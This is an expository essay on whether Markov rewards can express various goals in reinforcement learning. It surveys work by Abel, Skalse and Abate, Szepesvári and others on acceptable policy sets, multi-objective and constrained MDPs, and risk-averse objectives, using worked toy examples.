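Sometimes people judge a way of behaving rather than its results. A teacher might take a mark off late essays or ignore lateness, and either is fine as long as she treats every pupil the same. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether a reward can always convey goals of this kind. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has to turn a task she has in mind into a Markov reward for Bob, a learning agent that maximises expected return.

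### Three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states and actions, and that Alice knows exactly how it works but can't change the discount factor or what counts as a state. They consider only policies that never randomise, so a policy specifies one action for each state. The value V(π) of a policy π is its expected return from the start state. Alice can state her task in three ways:

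- A set of acceptable policies. A reward realises the task if all the acceptable policies tie for the highest value and every other policy has a lower one. A looser version lets the acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each of them beats every unacceptable policy.
- An order on policies. Alice makes comparisons such as "π₁ is better than π₂" or "π₃ and π₄ are equally good", and the values have to agree with all of them.
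- An order on trajectories. Alice compares histories of some fixed length, and their discounted returns have to agree with her comparisons. She might want Bob to reach a goal safely within 30 steps, or failing that to reach a halfway point within 20.

Here the reward only has to agree with the comparisons Alice makes, so her ranking can have gaps, even though gaps violate the completeness axiom.

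Naming one best policy doesn't distinguish among the others, though it is simpler than naming a set of acceptable ones. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. If the task is only to reach the goal as fast as possible, walking into the fire and standing still at the start are both just suboptimal, though Alice, who sets the task, surely thinks the fire is worse.

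Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three kinds includes tasks with no Markov reward. The tasks in their two small counterexamples lack one for quite different reasons.

### A state that Bob never reaches

Suppose Bob is a gardening robot that can never enter the greenhouse. Alice accepts only the policy that plants red tulips in the garden and would water the orchids if Bob were in the greenhouse. A second policy also plants red tulips but would let the orchids die. The two policies lead to the same histories, so every reward gives them the same return, and none can rank the policy Alice accepts above the other.

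Bowling and colleagues reply that this isn't a goal in their sense, because they rank policies by the gambles over histories that the policies produce, and the two policies here produce the same gamble. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, calls such a set of acceptable policies inconsistent and excludes it from the start.

People care what a lifeguard would do in an emergency that never happens, but only because it might have happened. If there is any chance that Bob starts in the greenhouse, Alice can solve the problem by giving a reward of 1 for each action the acceptable policy would take and 0 for any other. Neglecting the orchids then lowers Bob's expected reward. The first counterexample therefore affects only goals about situations that Alice is certain will never arise, and it is hard to see what she loses by giving up those goals.

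### Two flower beds

In the second, more serious counterexample, Bob plants the front and back beds in turn, forever, choosing red or white tulips each time. Alice wants the beds to have different colours and doesn't mind which bed gets which colour. The state records only which bed Bob is at.

Write V(red, white) for the value of planting red at the front and white at the back. With γ = 0.9, the discounted number of visits to the front bed is F = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, and for the back bed it is B = 0.9 × F, or about 4.74. The values of the two acceptable policies are

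$$V(\text{red, white}) = F\,r(\text{front, red}) + B\,r(\text{back, white}),$$

$$V(\text{white, red}) = F\,r(\text{front, white}) + B\,r(\text{back, red}).$$

Their sum contains each of the four possible rewards once. So does the sum for the two unacceptable policies, so

$$V(\text{red, white}) + V(\text{white, red}) = V(\text{red, red}) + V(\text{white, white}).$$

If both acceptable policies had higher value than both unacceptable ones, the left side would have to be larger than the right. No Markov reward can make it larger, even under the looser version of the task. The same sum rules out an order on two-step histories that ranks mixed colours above matching ones.

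Abel and colleagues add that choosing a different discount factor or changing where Bob's actions lead would not help Alice. The sum above no longer applies if the actions affect how often Bob visits each bed, but a more general argument does. Suppose red-white is the best policy. Bob can get from white-red to red-white by changing one bed at a time, and the policy improvement theorem implies that some sequence of such changes never lowers the value. The first change makes both beds the same colour, whichever bed it affects. So at least one single-colour policy is at least as good as white-red, a policy Alice accepts.

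Now suppose Alice wants at least some red in the garden, so three of the four policies are acceptable. A reward of 1 for red and 0 for white gives the following values.

| Front | Back | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | Yes | 10 |
| Red | White | Yes | 5.26 |
| White | Red | Yes | 4.74 |
| White | White | No | 0 |

All three acceptable policies have a higher value than the fourth, so the reward realises the looser version. The strict version is impossible because if the three acceptable policies all had the same value v, the equation above would give V(white, white) = v + v − v = v, and the unacceptable policy would tie with them.

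Whether this matters depends on what Alice needs. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) starts from an existing reward and looks for a small change that makes every near-optimal policy under the new reward admissible and also good under the old one. If Alice only needs Bob to end up with an acceptable policy, she can get even beds of different colours, by giving a reward of 1 for red at the front and 1 for white at the back. Red-white then has a value of 10, and every other policy has a much lower value. But white-red, which she likes just as much, has a value of 0, below both of the policies she rejects. The reward therefore works if Bob learns to maximise it, but it would mislead Alice if she used it to judge his policy partway through training.

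### Finding the reward, or showing that there is none

Let ρ(s,a) be the discounted number of times a policy is expected to take action a in state s. The value of the policy is then a weighted sum of the rewards,

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

Alice knows the environment, so she can calculate every ρ, and only the rewards are unknown. A comparison between two policies therefore becomes a linear inequality in the rewards. Computers can solve large systems of these quickly by linear programming, a method for maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints. For the strict version of a set of acceptable policies, the procedure goes as follows:

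1. List the fringe, which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
2. Calculate ρ for every acceptable policy and every policy on the fringe.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value.
4. Require every policy on the fringe to fall short of that value by at least ε.
5. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. (The rewards need an upper and a lower limit, or doubling them would double ε.) If the largest ε is above zero, those rewards realise the task. If it isn't, no Markov reward does.

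For the two beds, the fringe is red-red and white-white. Adding their inequalities gives V(red, red) + V(white, white) + 2ε ≤ V(red, white) + V(white, red). The two sums of values are equal, so ε can't be positive, and the procedure correctly returns that there is no reward.

Checking the fringe is enough, by the same one-change-at-a-time argument. From any unacceptable policy, Bob can reach an optimal policy through single changes that never lower the value. That optimal policy must be acceptable. If it weren't, an improving path from an acceptable policy would have to cross the fringe, where values are lower. The path from the unacceptable policy therefore enters the acceptable set through a fringe policy, and the starting policy can't be better than that fringe policy. This saves a lot of work, because with four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but each has only eight neighbours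 that differ from it in one state.

For an order on policies or trajectories, each of Alice's comparisons becomes a constraint. In all three cases the running time is polynomial, so it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. But the input includes Alice's list of policies or comparisons, which can be enormous. A grid with 20 cells and four actions has about a trillion policies, and "anything that avoids the fire" could include a large share of them. The result shows that checking a task is easy once it is written out, but it doesn't show that Alice can write it out.

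Abel and colleagues conjectured that one could characterise the inexpressible tasks exactly, and Miura did so for the looser version of a set of acceptable policies. Treat each policy's list of visit counts ρ as a point in space. A suitable reward exists if and only if no weighted average of the acceptable points is also a weighted average of the unacceptable ones. With the two beds, the point halfway between the acceptable policies is also halfway between the unacceptable ones. (Miura shows that two rewards, each with a minimum total, can express this task, but that goes beyond a single scalar.)

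The procedure also depends on rewards that can be any real number. Abel and colleagues prove that if rewards can only be 0 or 1, finding a reward function that fits a list of policy comparisons is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. Their proof translates a logic puzzle into a reward-design problem. Each true-or-false variable v gets two final states, "v" and "not v", and a reward of 1 means true. If Alice ranks an even gamble between those two states strictly between a certain reward of 0 and a certain reward of 1, exactly one of them must have a reward of 1. If she ranks an even gamble over "u", "v" and "w" above a certain reward of 0, at least one of the three must be true. A reward function that fits all her comparisons therefore solves the puzzle.

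### One reward for several environments

If Alice doesn't know which of several environments Bob will be in, she can put the constraints for all of them into one linear program. But even if each environment has a reward that works for the task, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. Suppose a robot starts in the kitchen or the hall with equal probability and has two buttons. In one house, button 1 keeps it where it is and button 2 moves it to the other room. In another, the buttons are swapped. Alice accepts policies that press button 1 in the kitchen and button 2 in the hall.

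In the first house, such a policy keeps the robot in the kitchen for good, so the reward has to favor the kitchen. In the second, it keeps the robot in the hall, so the reward has to favor the hall. A reward that depends only on the room can't do both. Abel and colleagues conclude that Alice has to know precisely which environment Bob will inhabit.

That conclusion is stronger than the example supports. If the reward can also depend on the button, a reward of 1 for each acceptable press works in both houses. Abel and colleagues limit the result to rewards on states, and only suspect that similar cases exist for richer rewards. The example is perhaps a bigger problem for Alice's way of stating the task. If she listed those button presses because she wanted the robot in the kitchen, her set of acceptable policies is wrong for the second house. A ranking of histories would still apply there,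 because it doesn't refer to the environment.

### How often random tasks have a reward

Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are by randomly generating small environments. These usually had four states, three actions and γ = 0.95. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, usually with two policies per set, and ran the procedure on each set. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the number of acceptable policies, how random the transitions were and how much the acceptable policies differed.

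In nearly every setting, there were some tasks that no reward could express. Rewards could express more tasks under the looser version than under the strict one. The share of expressible tasks fell as the number of acceptable policies grew, and fell most clearly as those policies became more different from each other. Abel and colleagues caution that these trends may depend on the environments they used.

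A hand calculation shows that, if every policy reaches every state, a reward can express a set of two acceptable policies exactly when the two differ in only one state. If they differ in more, changing one into the other a state at a time always passes through an unacceptable policy, as with the flower beds. Each of the 81 policies differs in one state from eight of the other 80, so only 10% of randomly chosen pairs would be expressible. But random sets aren't a fair sample of what people want. Someone who accepts two policies usually has a reason that covers both, which may make the pair easier or harder to express than a random one.

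Their second experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward that the procedure finds. The environment was a four-by-three grid with a wall, a flag and a fire. The agent slipped 35% of the time, moving at right angles to the direction it had chosen. Alice accepted two very cautious policies. Under both, an agent next to the fire chose a direction that couldn't take it into the fire, and relied on slips to make progress.

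The agent learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return from each action in each state. It trained for 250 episodes of ten steps each, and Abel and colleagues repeated the experiment 50 times. With the designed reward, it quickly learned one of the acceptable policies. With the ordinary reward of +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, it learned more slowly and ended slightly short of a perfect match.

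This confirms that the designed reward works, but the comparison doesn't test two ways of stating the same goal, because the ordinary reward was never meant to produce those two policies. Abel and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that fast learning is expected because the acceptable policies contain so much knowledge. Alice had already decided what to do in every cell, which she could not do for every position in chess.

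### Letting Bob see the other bed

According to Bowling and colleagues, tasks like the flower bed violate their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, which allows a first step to weaken a later preference but not to reverse it. Alice prefers white at the back if she has planted red at the front, and red at the back if she has planted white at the front. Weakening a single preference between red and white at the back could not produce both results.

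The natural fix is to add memory to the state, in this case only the colour Bob planted last, and give a reward of 1 whenever the new colour is different. Starting with either colour and then alternating earns 1 at every step after the first, for a return of 9, while planting a single colour earns nothing. Both acceptable policies now tie for the highest value, as the strict version requires.

In a summary for a general audience, also titled *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give the example of going all the way round a grid, clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the agent was already going, so the state must include its direction of travel. Bowling and colleagues report that *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) resolves the counterexample with a simple procedure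 for constructing the state. An older method, in *Rewarding Behaviors*, takes a history-dependent reward written in a suitable formal notation and automatically builds an equivalent model in which the reward is Markov.

Abel and colleagues give three reasons for keeping to Markov rewards on a fixed state in their 2021 paper: these rewards are an intuitive way to represent the immediate worth of a situation, they are standard in reinforcement learning, and rewards that depend on whole histories may be too hard to learn from. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues also suggest using the procedure as a diagnostic. If it finds no reward, the state may leave out something that the task depends on. That seems the most useful way to interpret the flower-bed result, and it means Alice should give Bob more to remember before she gives up on reward.

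### Whether a goal may be about the policy itself

Subramani and colleagues also define an objective as a ranking of policies, for much the same reason given earlier for the ranking reading. Training sometimes can't find the optimal policy, so it helps if the reward also orders the imperfect ones correctly. Bowling and colleagues' goals rank policies too, but the ranking has to follow from preferences over histories. Abel and colleagues let Alice rank policies directly, and she needs no reason for her ranking.

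Consistent treatment of people is a good test of this dispute. Suppose a housing office uses a program to decide applications from Ann and Ben, whose finances are identical. The office would accept approving both or refusing both, but not approving one and refusing the other. If the program decides both applications in the same run, the history contains both decisions. As with the flower beds, the program then only needs to remember its first decision.

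But suppose only one of them applies, each with probability 1/2. No history now contains an inconsistency. Whatever the program does, the file will show one person and one decision, and the unfairness lies in what the program would have decided for the other. Consider two ways of choosing a policy by tossing a coin:

- Toss a coin between "approve both" and "refuse both".
- Toss a coin between "approve only Ann" and "approve only Ben".

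Each coin toss leads to the same four histories with probability 1/4 each: Ann approved, Ann refused, Ben approved and Ben refused. If both consistent policies are better than both inconsistent ones, the independence axiom implies that the first coin toss is better than the second. But the two tosses are identical as gambles over histories. So no utility over histories fits the office's goal, and neither does any reward, even one that depends on the entire history. Adding memory doesn't help, because there is nothing in the past to remember. Miura notes that sets of acceptable policies can violate independence in general, and in this case the violation looks reasonable.

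The goal of being unpredictable raises the same difficulty. A footballer who shoots penalties left or right with equal probability has an expected return halfway between always shooting left and always shooting right, so no reward on single kicks can make the mixture strictly better than both. If the footballer wants to be unpredictable only to score more, a reward for scoring is enough, as long as the environment includes a goalkeeper who has studied earlier kicks. A footballer who valued unpredictability for its own sake would have a goal about the policy itself.

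Bowling and colleagues object that a goal defined by behaviour leaves little to compute. This is a fair objection to Alice's cautious policies in the grid, which prescribe a move for every cell. It has less force against "treat Ann and Ben alike", because the program must still work out whether to approve them. There is also some evidence that people evaluate whole policies. Abel and colleagues cite a 2017 study by James MacGlashan and others, which found that the rewards people give a learning agent tend to depend on its entire policy, not just its current state.

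A defender of outcomes can still make consistency part of the history. The office could run the program on each application twice, once with the name changed, and record both answers. Its observations would then include the comparison, and it could withhold the reward whenever the answers differ. Or it could treat a thousand decisions as one long history and look for a pattern, although a pattern is only statistical evidence about the policy. Either method might work well in practice, but each makes the goal expressible by changing what the office observes. The office also has to know that it cares about the policy before it can think of running the test.

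## Several objectives, constraints, risk and keeping options open

A self-driving taxi should be safe, punctual and cheap to run. Its owner may also want it to avoid routes that usually save a minute but sometimes add an hour, and to stay out of places it can't get back from. In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, a 2022 workshop paper, Skalse and Abate argued that the hypothesis is false because no scalar Markov reward can express these three kinds of goal (meeting several objectives, avoiding risk and keeping options open). In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), they prove a theorem about each kind.

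Whether the theorems refute the hypothesis depends on what counts as expressing a goal. Skalse and Abate adopt the ranking reading, which requires the reward to rank all policies, including those that randomise, as the goal does. The reward must also work with the task's existing states, actions and discount factor, so they rule out adding memory, the solution to the flower-bed problem.

More goals can be expressed as rewards if only the optimal policies have to match. Skalse and Abate show that a set of policies can be exactly the optimal ones for some reward if and only if it consists of all the policies that keep to a list of good actions in each state. One such reward gives 0 for listed actions and −1 for all others. "Always go in the same direction" still can't be expressed, because a policy that goes left in some states and right in others uses only listed actions. Neither can "play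 rock, paper and scissors equally often", because always playing rock would have to be optimal too.

### Balancing several totals

Suppose a water company sends one tanker a day to either a northern or a southern village, and each village has its own reward of 1 per delivery. With γ = 0.9, a delivery every day forever adds up to 10, so a policy that goes north 70% of the time has expected totals of 7 for the north and 3 for the south. The company needs a rule that ranks policies by these pairs of totals. Skalse and Abate consider four such rules, among others:

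| Rule | Ranking of three policies (north/south) |
|---|---|
| Strict priority: the north first, the south only to break ties | 9/1, then 7/3, then 5/5 |
| Worst case: the higher the smaller total, the better | 5/5, then 7/3, then 9/1 |
| Thresholds: count the villages that get at least 4 | 5/5, then 7/3 and 9/1 equally |
| Constraint: as much as possible for the south, once the north has 6 | 7/3, then 9/1, then 5/5 |

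Their first theorem concerns any rule of this kind. If some Markov reward ranks all policies as the rule does, then a fixed weighted sum of the separate rewards does so too:

$$R(s,a) = w_1 R_1(s,a) + w_2 R_2(s,a) + \cdots + w_k R_k(s,a).$$

The proof relies on a policy's value being a linear function of its visit counts. If two policies have the same total on all k objectives, the rule ranks them equally, so the single reward must give them the same value. A linear function that stays constant whenever k other linear functions do must be a linear combination of those k functions, plus a constant.

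Skalse and Abate compare this with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about groups of people. Suppose a group and all its members rank gambles by expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Harsanyi's theorem covers a finite set of outcomes and all gambles over them, while the new theorem allows infinitely many histories and needs only the gambles that some policy can produce.

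In the tanker example, let q be the share of trips that go north. A weighted sum gives the policy a value of 10[qw₁ + (1 − q)w₂], which steadily rises, steadily falls or stays the same as q increases from 0 to 1. Under the worst-case rule, policies get better until q reaches 0.5 and then get worse. The threshold rule ranks all policies with q from 0.4 to 0.6 equally and places them above the rest, which are also tied. Under the constraint, policies get better until q reaches 0.6 and then get worse. No weights can reproduce any of these three rankings.

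In the tanker example, a single reward can express strict priority for the north. Any two policies that tie on northern deliveries also tie on southern ones, so it is enough to reward northern deliveries alone. In most of the exceptions that Skalse and Abate list, all but one of the rewards can likewise be ignored.

In general, a reward signal can't express strict priority either. Suppose a delivery robot must above all avoid injuring people, and should deliver as many parcels as it can without adding to that risk. The designer sets the penalty for an injury equal to the value of a million parcels. A policy that delivers 10 parcels with no risk scores 10, but one that delivers 11 with a one-in-two-million risk of an injury scores 11 − 0.5 = 10.5. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because the robot can make the risk arbitrarily small by randomising, and a small enough risk will always be worth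 an extra parcel.

This failure is less serious than it sounds. A finite task has only finitely many policies that don't randomise, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in risk between them. A large enough penalty ranks all of these policies correctly and makes the right one optimal, but to choose the penalty, the designer would have to know roughly how small that difference is.

All four rules also rank policies by expected totals, which many people wouldn't want. Suppose the company tosses a coin once and then sends every tanker to the winning village forever. The expected totals are 5 and 5, so the worst-case rule rates this policy as highly as any, even though one village gets no water. A company that cares what the worse-off village actually receives has a different goal, in which the utility of a history is the smaller of its two totals. Under that goal, the coin toss scores 0.

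The theorem doesn't cover this second goal, which gives different scores to policies with the same expected totals, such as the coin toss and an even split. The goal satisfies the four classical axioms, and it has a Markov reward once the state records both totals so far and, because of the discounting, the date. Under the goal about expected totals, going north forever and going south forever both score 0, while a coin toss between them scores 5. This violates independence in the same way as the parent with one toy, and adding memory to the state can't fix it.

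### A constraint that calls for chance

In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises one expected total reward while keeping others above set thresholds. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives the example of a government trying to limit the spread of a virus in an epidemic while keeping the economy going.

His worked example has two states, left and right. On the left, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the constraint reward. On the right it can only stay, which earns 1 on both. The agent starts on the left with probability 0.8, γ is 0 so that only the first step counts, and the expected constraint reward must be at least 0. If p is the probability of staying when on the left, then

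$$\text{main} = 0.8(1-p) + 0.2, \qquad \text{constraint} = -0.8(1-p) + 0.2.$$

The constraint holds when p is at least 0.75, and the main reward falls as p rises, so 0.75 is optimal.

| Probability of staying | Main reward | Constraint reward | Allowed? | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −0.6 | No | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 0 | Yes | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.4 |

The only allowed policy that doesn't randomise is always to stay, and it earns half as much as the best policy. The best policy also depends on how likely the agent is to start in each state. If the chance of starting on the left were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the best policy would be to stay with probability 1/3. By contrast, an ordinary MDP always has a policy that never randomises and is optimal from every starting state.

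Adding λ times the constraint reward to the main reward turns this into an ordinary task, but no value of λ makes the solution the only optimal policy. Moving right from the left state now earns 1 − λ, and staying earns 0. If λ is below 1, the agent always moves and breaks the constraint, and if λ is above 1, it always stays and is too cautious. At exactly 1, which is the right multiplier, every policy earns 0.4, as the last column shows, so the policy that breaks the constraint is as optimal as the solution.

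Szepesvári calls this the scalarisation fallacy. Any Markov reward has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, so if a constrained problem can be solved only by randomising, any reward that makes its solution optimal also makes some wrong policy optimal. He compares it to rock, paper, scissors. If Bob plays all three with equal probability, Alice does equally well whatever she plays, but playing all three with equal probability is her only strategy that Bob can't exploit by changing his own.

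A multiplier can still be useful if it changes during training. In a method Szepesvári describes, λ rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls while there is slack, and the policy gradually improves on the current combined reward. He argues that λ must adjust faster than the policy, although most papers on the subject do the opposite. In his simulation of a task with one state and two actions, the policy settled at the correct probability of 0.5 when λ adjusted faster. With the speeds reversed, the policy kept swinging between its extremes. Even the successful run oscillated and converged slowly, and he had not seen a complete proof that the method works.

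Many organisations would rather not randomise, because a random decision about a customer is hard to justify. But ruling out randomisation can make the problem much harder. Szepesvári explains a result by Eugene Feinberg, who showed that it is NP-hard to check whether any policy that doesn't randomise meets a set of constraints. In one example, a salesman travels between N cities and gets a reward of 1 each time he leaves home. If he follows a fixed rule, his return is exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ) only if he gets home every N days, which requires visiting every city once. Two constraints can set this value as both the minimum and the maximum return. Checking whether a fixed rule can meet them then means solving the notoriously hard problem of finding a round trip through all the cities. If the agent may randomise, linear programming solves the constrained problem.

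Giving a policy memory does not remove the need for a better goal here. Skalse and Abate suggest that the worst-case rule can require memory, because the right choice may depend on how much each objective has received so far. This is true when the rule applies to actual totals, but memory is unnecessary when it applies to expected totals, because Szepesvári shows that for any policy there is a memoryless one with the same expected totals. In each state, the memoryless policy takes each action with the same frequency, suitably discounted, as the original policy did there.

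### The case for a single number

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can reply that a limit on an average is a strange thing to want. Bowling and colleagues make this precise with an example in which an agent acts twice, going left (L) or right (R) each time. The histories LL and RL give 1 on the main reward and −1 on the constraint reward, LR gives 0 and −1, and RR gives 0 and 1. As before, the expected constraint reward must be at least 0.

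An even gamble between RL and RR is better than LL for certain, because the gamble just meets the constraint and LL breaks it. If a coin toss leads to RR on heads and LL on tails, the main reward averages 0.5 and the constraint reward averages 0, which is allowed. If tails leads to the gamble instead, the main reward averages only 0.25, so LL is now the better choice. Adding the same chance of RR to both options has reversed the preference, which violates independence.

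The reversal causes trouble once the coin lands. The best plan is to do LL on tails, but if tails comes up and the agent applies the constraint only to what can still happen, LL is forbidden. To carry out its plan, the agent has to count the safe result that heads would have brought. By the same reasoning, a taxi driver could justify speeding past a school because she might have been sent down an empty motorway instead.

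Constraints of this kind also break continuity. An even gamble between RL and RR is better than an even gamble between LR and RR, since both are allowed and the first earns more. But mixing any chance of LL into the better gamble makes it forbidden, so there is no break-even point. (Bowling and colleagues name RR as the forbidden history in this example, but by their own table it meets the constraint. LL works.)

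Another argument for the defence is that an agent makes trade-offs whether or not anyone states them. Whatever policy the taxi follows, it gives up some punctuality for some safety. If the agent may randomise, the combinations of expected totals it can achieve form a convex region, so any policy that can't be improved on one objective without losing on another maximises some weighted sum of the objectives. A designer who picks such a policy by a more complicated rule has implicitly chosen weights.

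This is a strong argument about which policy is best, and it suggests that many constraints are stand-ins for prices. A factory's average emissions may be capped because nobody has agreed on the cost of a tonne. But the argument doesn't recover the whole ranking of policies, and as the two-state example shows, the right weights may leave the chosen policy tied with others. The factory's owner also can't dismiss the cap as irrational. If the law limits average emissions, staying within that limit is part of the owner's goal, even if the limit leads to inconsistent preferences when a coin toss decides between policies.

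### Why some researchers want separate rewards

Researchers who work on several objectives at once think a single scalar reward is the special case. Silver and colleagues had defended it as the general problem, whose solution would cover specialised ones such as multi-objective learning. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a method for any number of rewards also handles one, but a method built for one doesn't handle several.

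They also point out that a linear weighting can't find every good compromise. Suppose the water company has one reservoir to build. A site in the north would be worth 10 to the northern village and nothing to the southern one, a site in the south would be the reverse, and a site halfway between would be worth 4 to each. If the two weights add up to 1, the north or south site scores at least 5 and the middle site scores 4, so no weighting selects the middle. Tossing a coin to choose between north and south gives each village 5 on average, but one of them ends up with nothing.

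This is a problem for weighted sums, which Silver and colleagues had mentioned as a way to represent several objectives, but not for scalar reward in general. The company can assign a reward of 4 to the middle site and 0 to the others. That reward is a single number that combines the two benefits non-linearly.

A better argument, and a good reason to give agents more than one signal, is that goals can change. An agent that receives only the sum of its rewards has no record of how much each objective contributed, so it has to learn again if the weights change. An agent that keeps a separate estimate for each objective can recombine the estimates almost at once. Vamplew and colleagues think this matters most for agents that keep learning for a long time in a changing world. But the argument is about what an agent should learn, and at any given moment such an agent may still be maximising a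 single combination of its objectives.

The biological evidence from Vamplew and colleagues has a similar limit. Evolution selects only for reproduction, but animals have many drives, and even the appetite for salt involves taste receptors, signals from the gut and sensors in the blood. Pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, and they conclude that no single reward signal could combine the two. That doesn't follow, because the weight on food can depend on how hungry the animal is. Brains may well solve the problem with separate drives, but an animal that can either flee or eat still has to choose one.

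Vamplew and colleagues also cite game theory results showing that a finite game always has a Nash equilibrium if each player has a single payoff, but may have none if players have several payoffs each. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. Having several objectives can therefore change a problem's mathematical properties, not just its notation. A defender of scalar reward could take the same result as a reason to avoid goals with several objectives.

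### Changing the reward, or making it a list

An agent with one of these goals can often still use ordinary reinforcement learning if its reward changes as it learns. Suppose a security robot should divide its time evenly between a kitchen and a hall. A fixed reward can make an even division optimal only by making every other division optimal too. The goal is an example of a convex MDP, in which the agent minimises a convex function of its visit counts, or equivalently maximises a concave one. One suitable function is the entropy,

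$$H(\rho) = -\rho_{\text{kitchen}} \ln \rho_{\text{kitchen}} - \rho_{\text{hall}} \ln \rho_{\text{hall}},$$

where ρ is the share of time spent in each room. It is highest when both shares are 0.5.

*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) treats such a task as a game between two players. One player chooses a policy that does well on the current reward, and the other changes the reward in response. For the robot, the reward in each room can be −ln ρ, where ρ is the share of its time it has spent there so far. If it has spent 80% of its time in the kitchen, the reward is 0.22 in the kitchen and 1.61 in the hall, so it goes to the hall. As it spends more time in the hall, the reward there drops, and over many rounds its average split of time between the rooms approaches 50/50. Constrained MDPs are a special case in which the second player sets the multiplier.

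Skalse and Abate propose something similar for any smooth rule that combines several totals. The agent works out how much a small increase in each total would improve the overall score, and uses these amounts as weights for its next update. A worst-case rule isn't smooth, but they give a smooth approximation to it:

$$\frac{\sum_i J_i\, e^{-\alpha J_i}}{\sum_i e^{-\alpha J_i}},$$

where Jᵢ is the expected total for objective i. With totals of 1 and 3, this gives the plain average of 2 when α is 0, about 1.24 when α is 1, and approaches the minimum of 1 as α grows.

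These methods use a different ordinary reward in each round, so they do not provide a single reward that expresses the goal. The designer has to state the goal in some other form, such as the entropy formula, and use the rewards to pursue it. This falls short of the reward hypothesis as Sutton worded it, but it is nearly as useful as a single reward to someone with a library of reinforcement-learning software. Szepesvári similarly finds the hypothesis limiting for problems with constraints, but still recommends that researchers understand the single-reward case thoroughly before they work on harder ones.

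A list of rewards, which Shakerinava and colleagues derive by dropping the continuity assumption, handles strict priorities more neatly. Building on work by Melvin Hausner, they identify a simple condition under which a goal needs a list of two rewards, and find that optimal policies keep many of the convenient properties they lose in constrained MDPs.

When both entries have the same discount factor, the delivery robot can discard every action in each state that isn't best for safety, then pick the best of the remaining actions for speed. The resulting policy never needs to randomise and is optimal from every starting state. But speed matters only when two actions are exactly equal in safety. If every trip carries some tiny risk, the robot will stay in the depot forever. A designer who finds that absurd has to say how much extra risk is acceptable, which means going back to a threshold or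 a fixed rate for trading risk against speed.

### Attitudes to risk

Most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than a 50% chance of $2 million, although the gamble is worth $1 million on average. Economists usually explain this with a concave utility function, under which each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of the dollar amount, for instance, the certain sum has a utility of about 949 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 707.

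A designer might want an agent to treat its return in the same way, and maximise the expected value of √G instead of G. She could try to find a new Markov reward whose return is always the square root of the old one. The second theorem of Skalse and Abate shows that she will not succeed. If γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all possible histories in the same order, then their returns are related by

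$$G_1 = b\,G_2 + a, \qquad b > 0.$$

An agent that avoids risk still prefers more reward to less, so the new reward has to rank individual histories as the old one did. By the theorem, the new reward can then only be a rescaling of the old one, which does not change the agent's attitude to gambles. The new reward therefore cannot express any of the standard risk-averse utilities (exponential, logarithmic, quadratic or power).

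The proof can be illustrated with γ = 0.5 and three kinds of step, which earn 0, 0.6 and 1. Earning 0.6 forever gives a return of 1.2, and so does endlessly repeating the pattern 1, 0, 0, 1. Any reward that ranks histories in the same order must make these two histories tie. Rescaled so that the worst step earns 0 and the best earns 1, that reward still gives the repeating pattern a return of 1.2, so the middle step must still earn 0.6. The same argument works for any middle value, because when γ is at least 0.5, sequences of 0s and 1s can produce every return between the lowest and the highest.

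Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs a condition on γ, but it does need one of some kind. With γ = 0.1, the first step on which two histories differ determines which has the higher return, so rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 rank all histories exactly as rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1 do. This hardly matters in practice, where γ is usually 0.9 or more.

A more important limit is that the theorem counts every sequence of states and actions, including those that can't happen in the task. If each state can be reached by only one route, as in a branching tree, a designer can give a reward equal to any function of the return at the end of each branch. Skalse and Abate reply that the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and that the reward would no longer work in another one.

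Recording the total reward so far in the state is a simpler fix that avoids that objection. Without discounting, if the total is c and the next reward is x, the designer can again replace x with the change in utility, √(c + x) − √c. A reward of 4 then becomes 2 for an agent with a total of 0, but only about 0.54 for an agent with a total of 12. The expected return now ranks all policies as the risk-averse goal does. The same rule works in every environment, so the designer needs no knowledge of the environment to apply it.

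Ávila Pires and colleagues use a version of this for discounted tasks in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. They add a rescaled total of past rewards to the state, and their method learns the whole distribution of returns instead of only its average. The method can therefore pursue some goals for which an ordinary reward with a fixed discount would not be enough.

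Some forms of risk aversion are not a matter of memory. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that maximises its average return minus a penalty for variance. The agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of what it received always gives a total of 1. If the penalty is 3 times the variance, the first policy scores 0.75 and the second scores 1, so the agent should choose the opposite, which requires remembering what it received.

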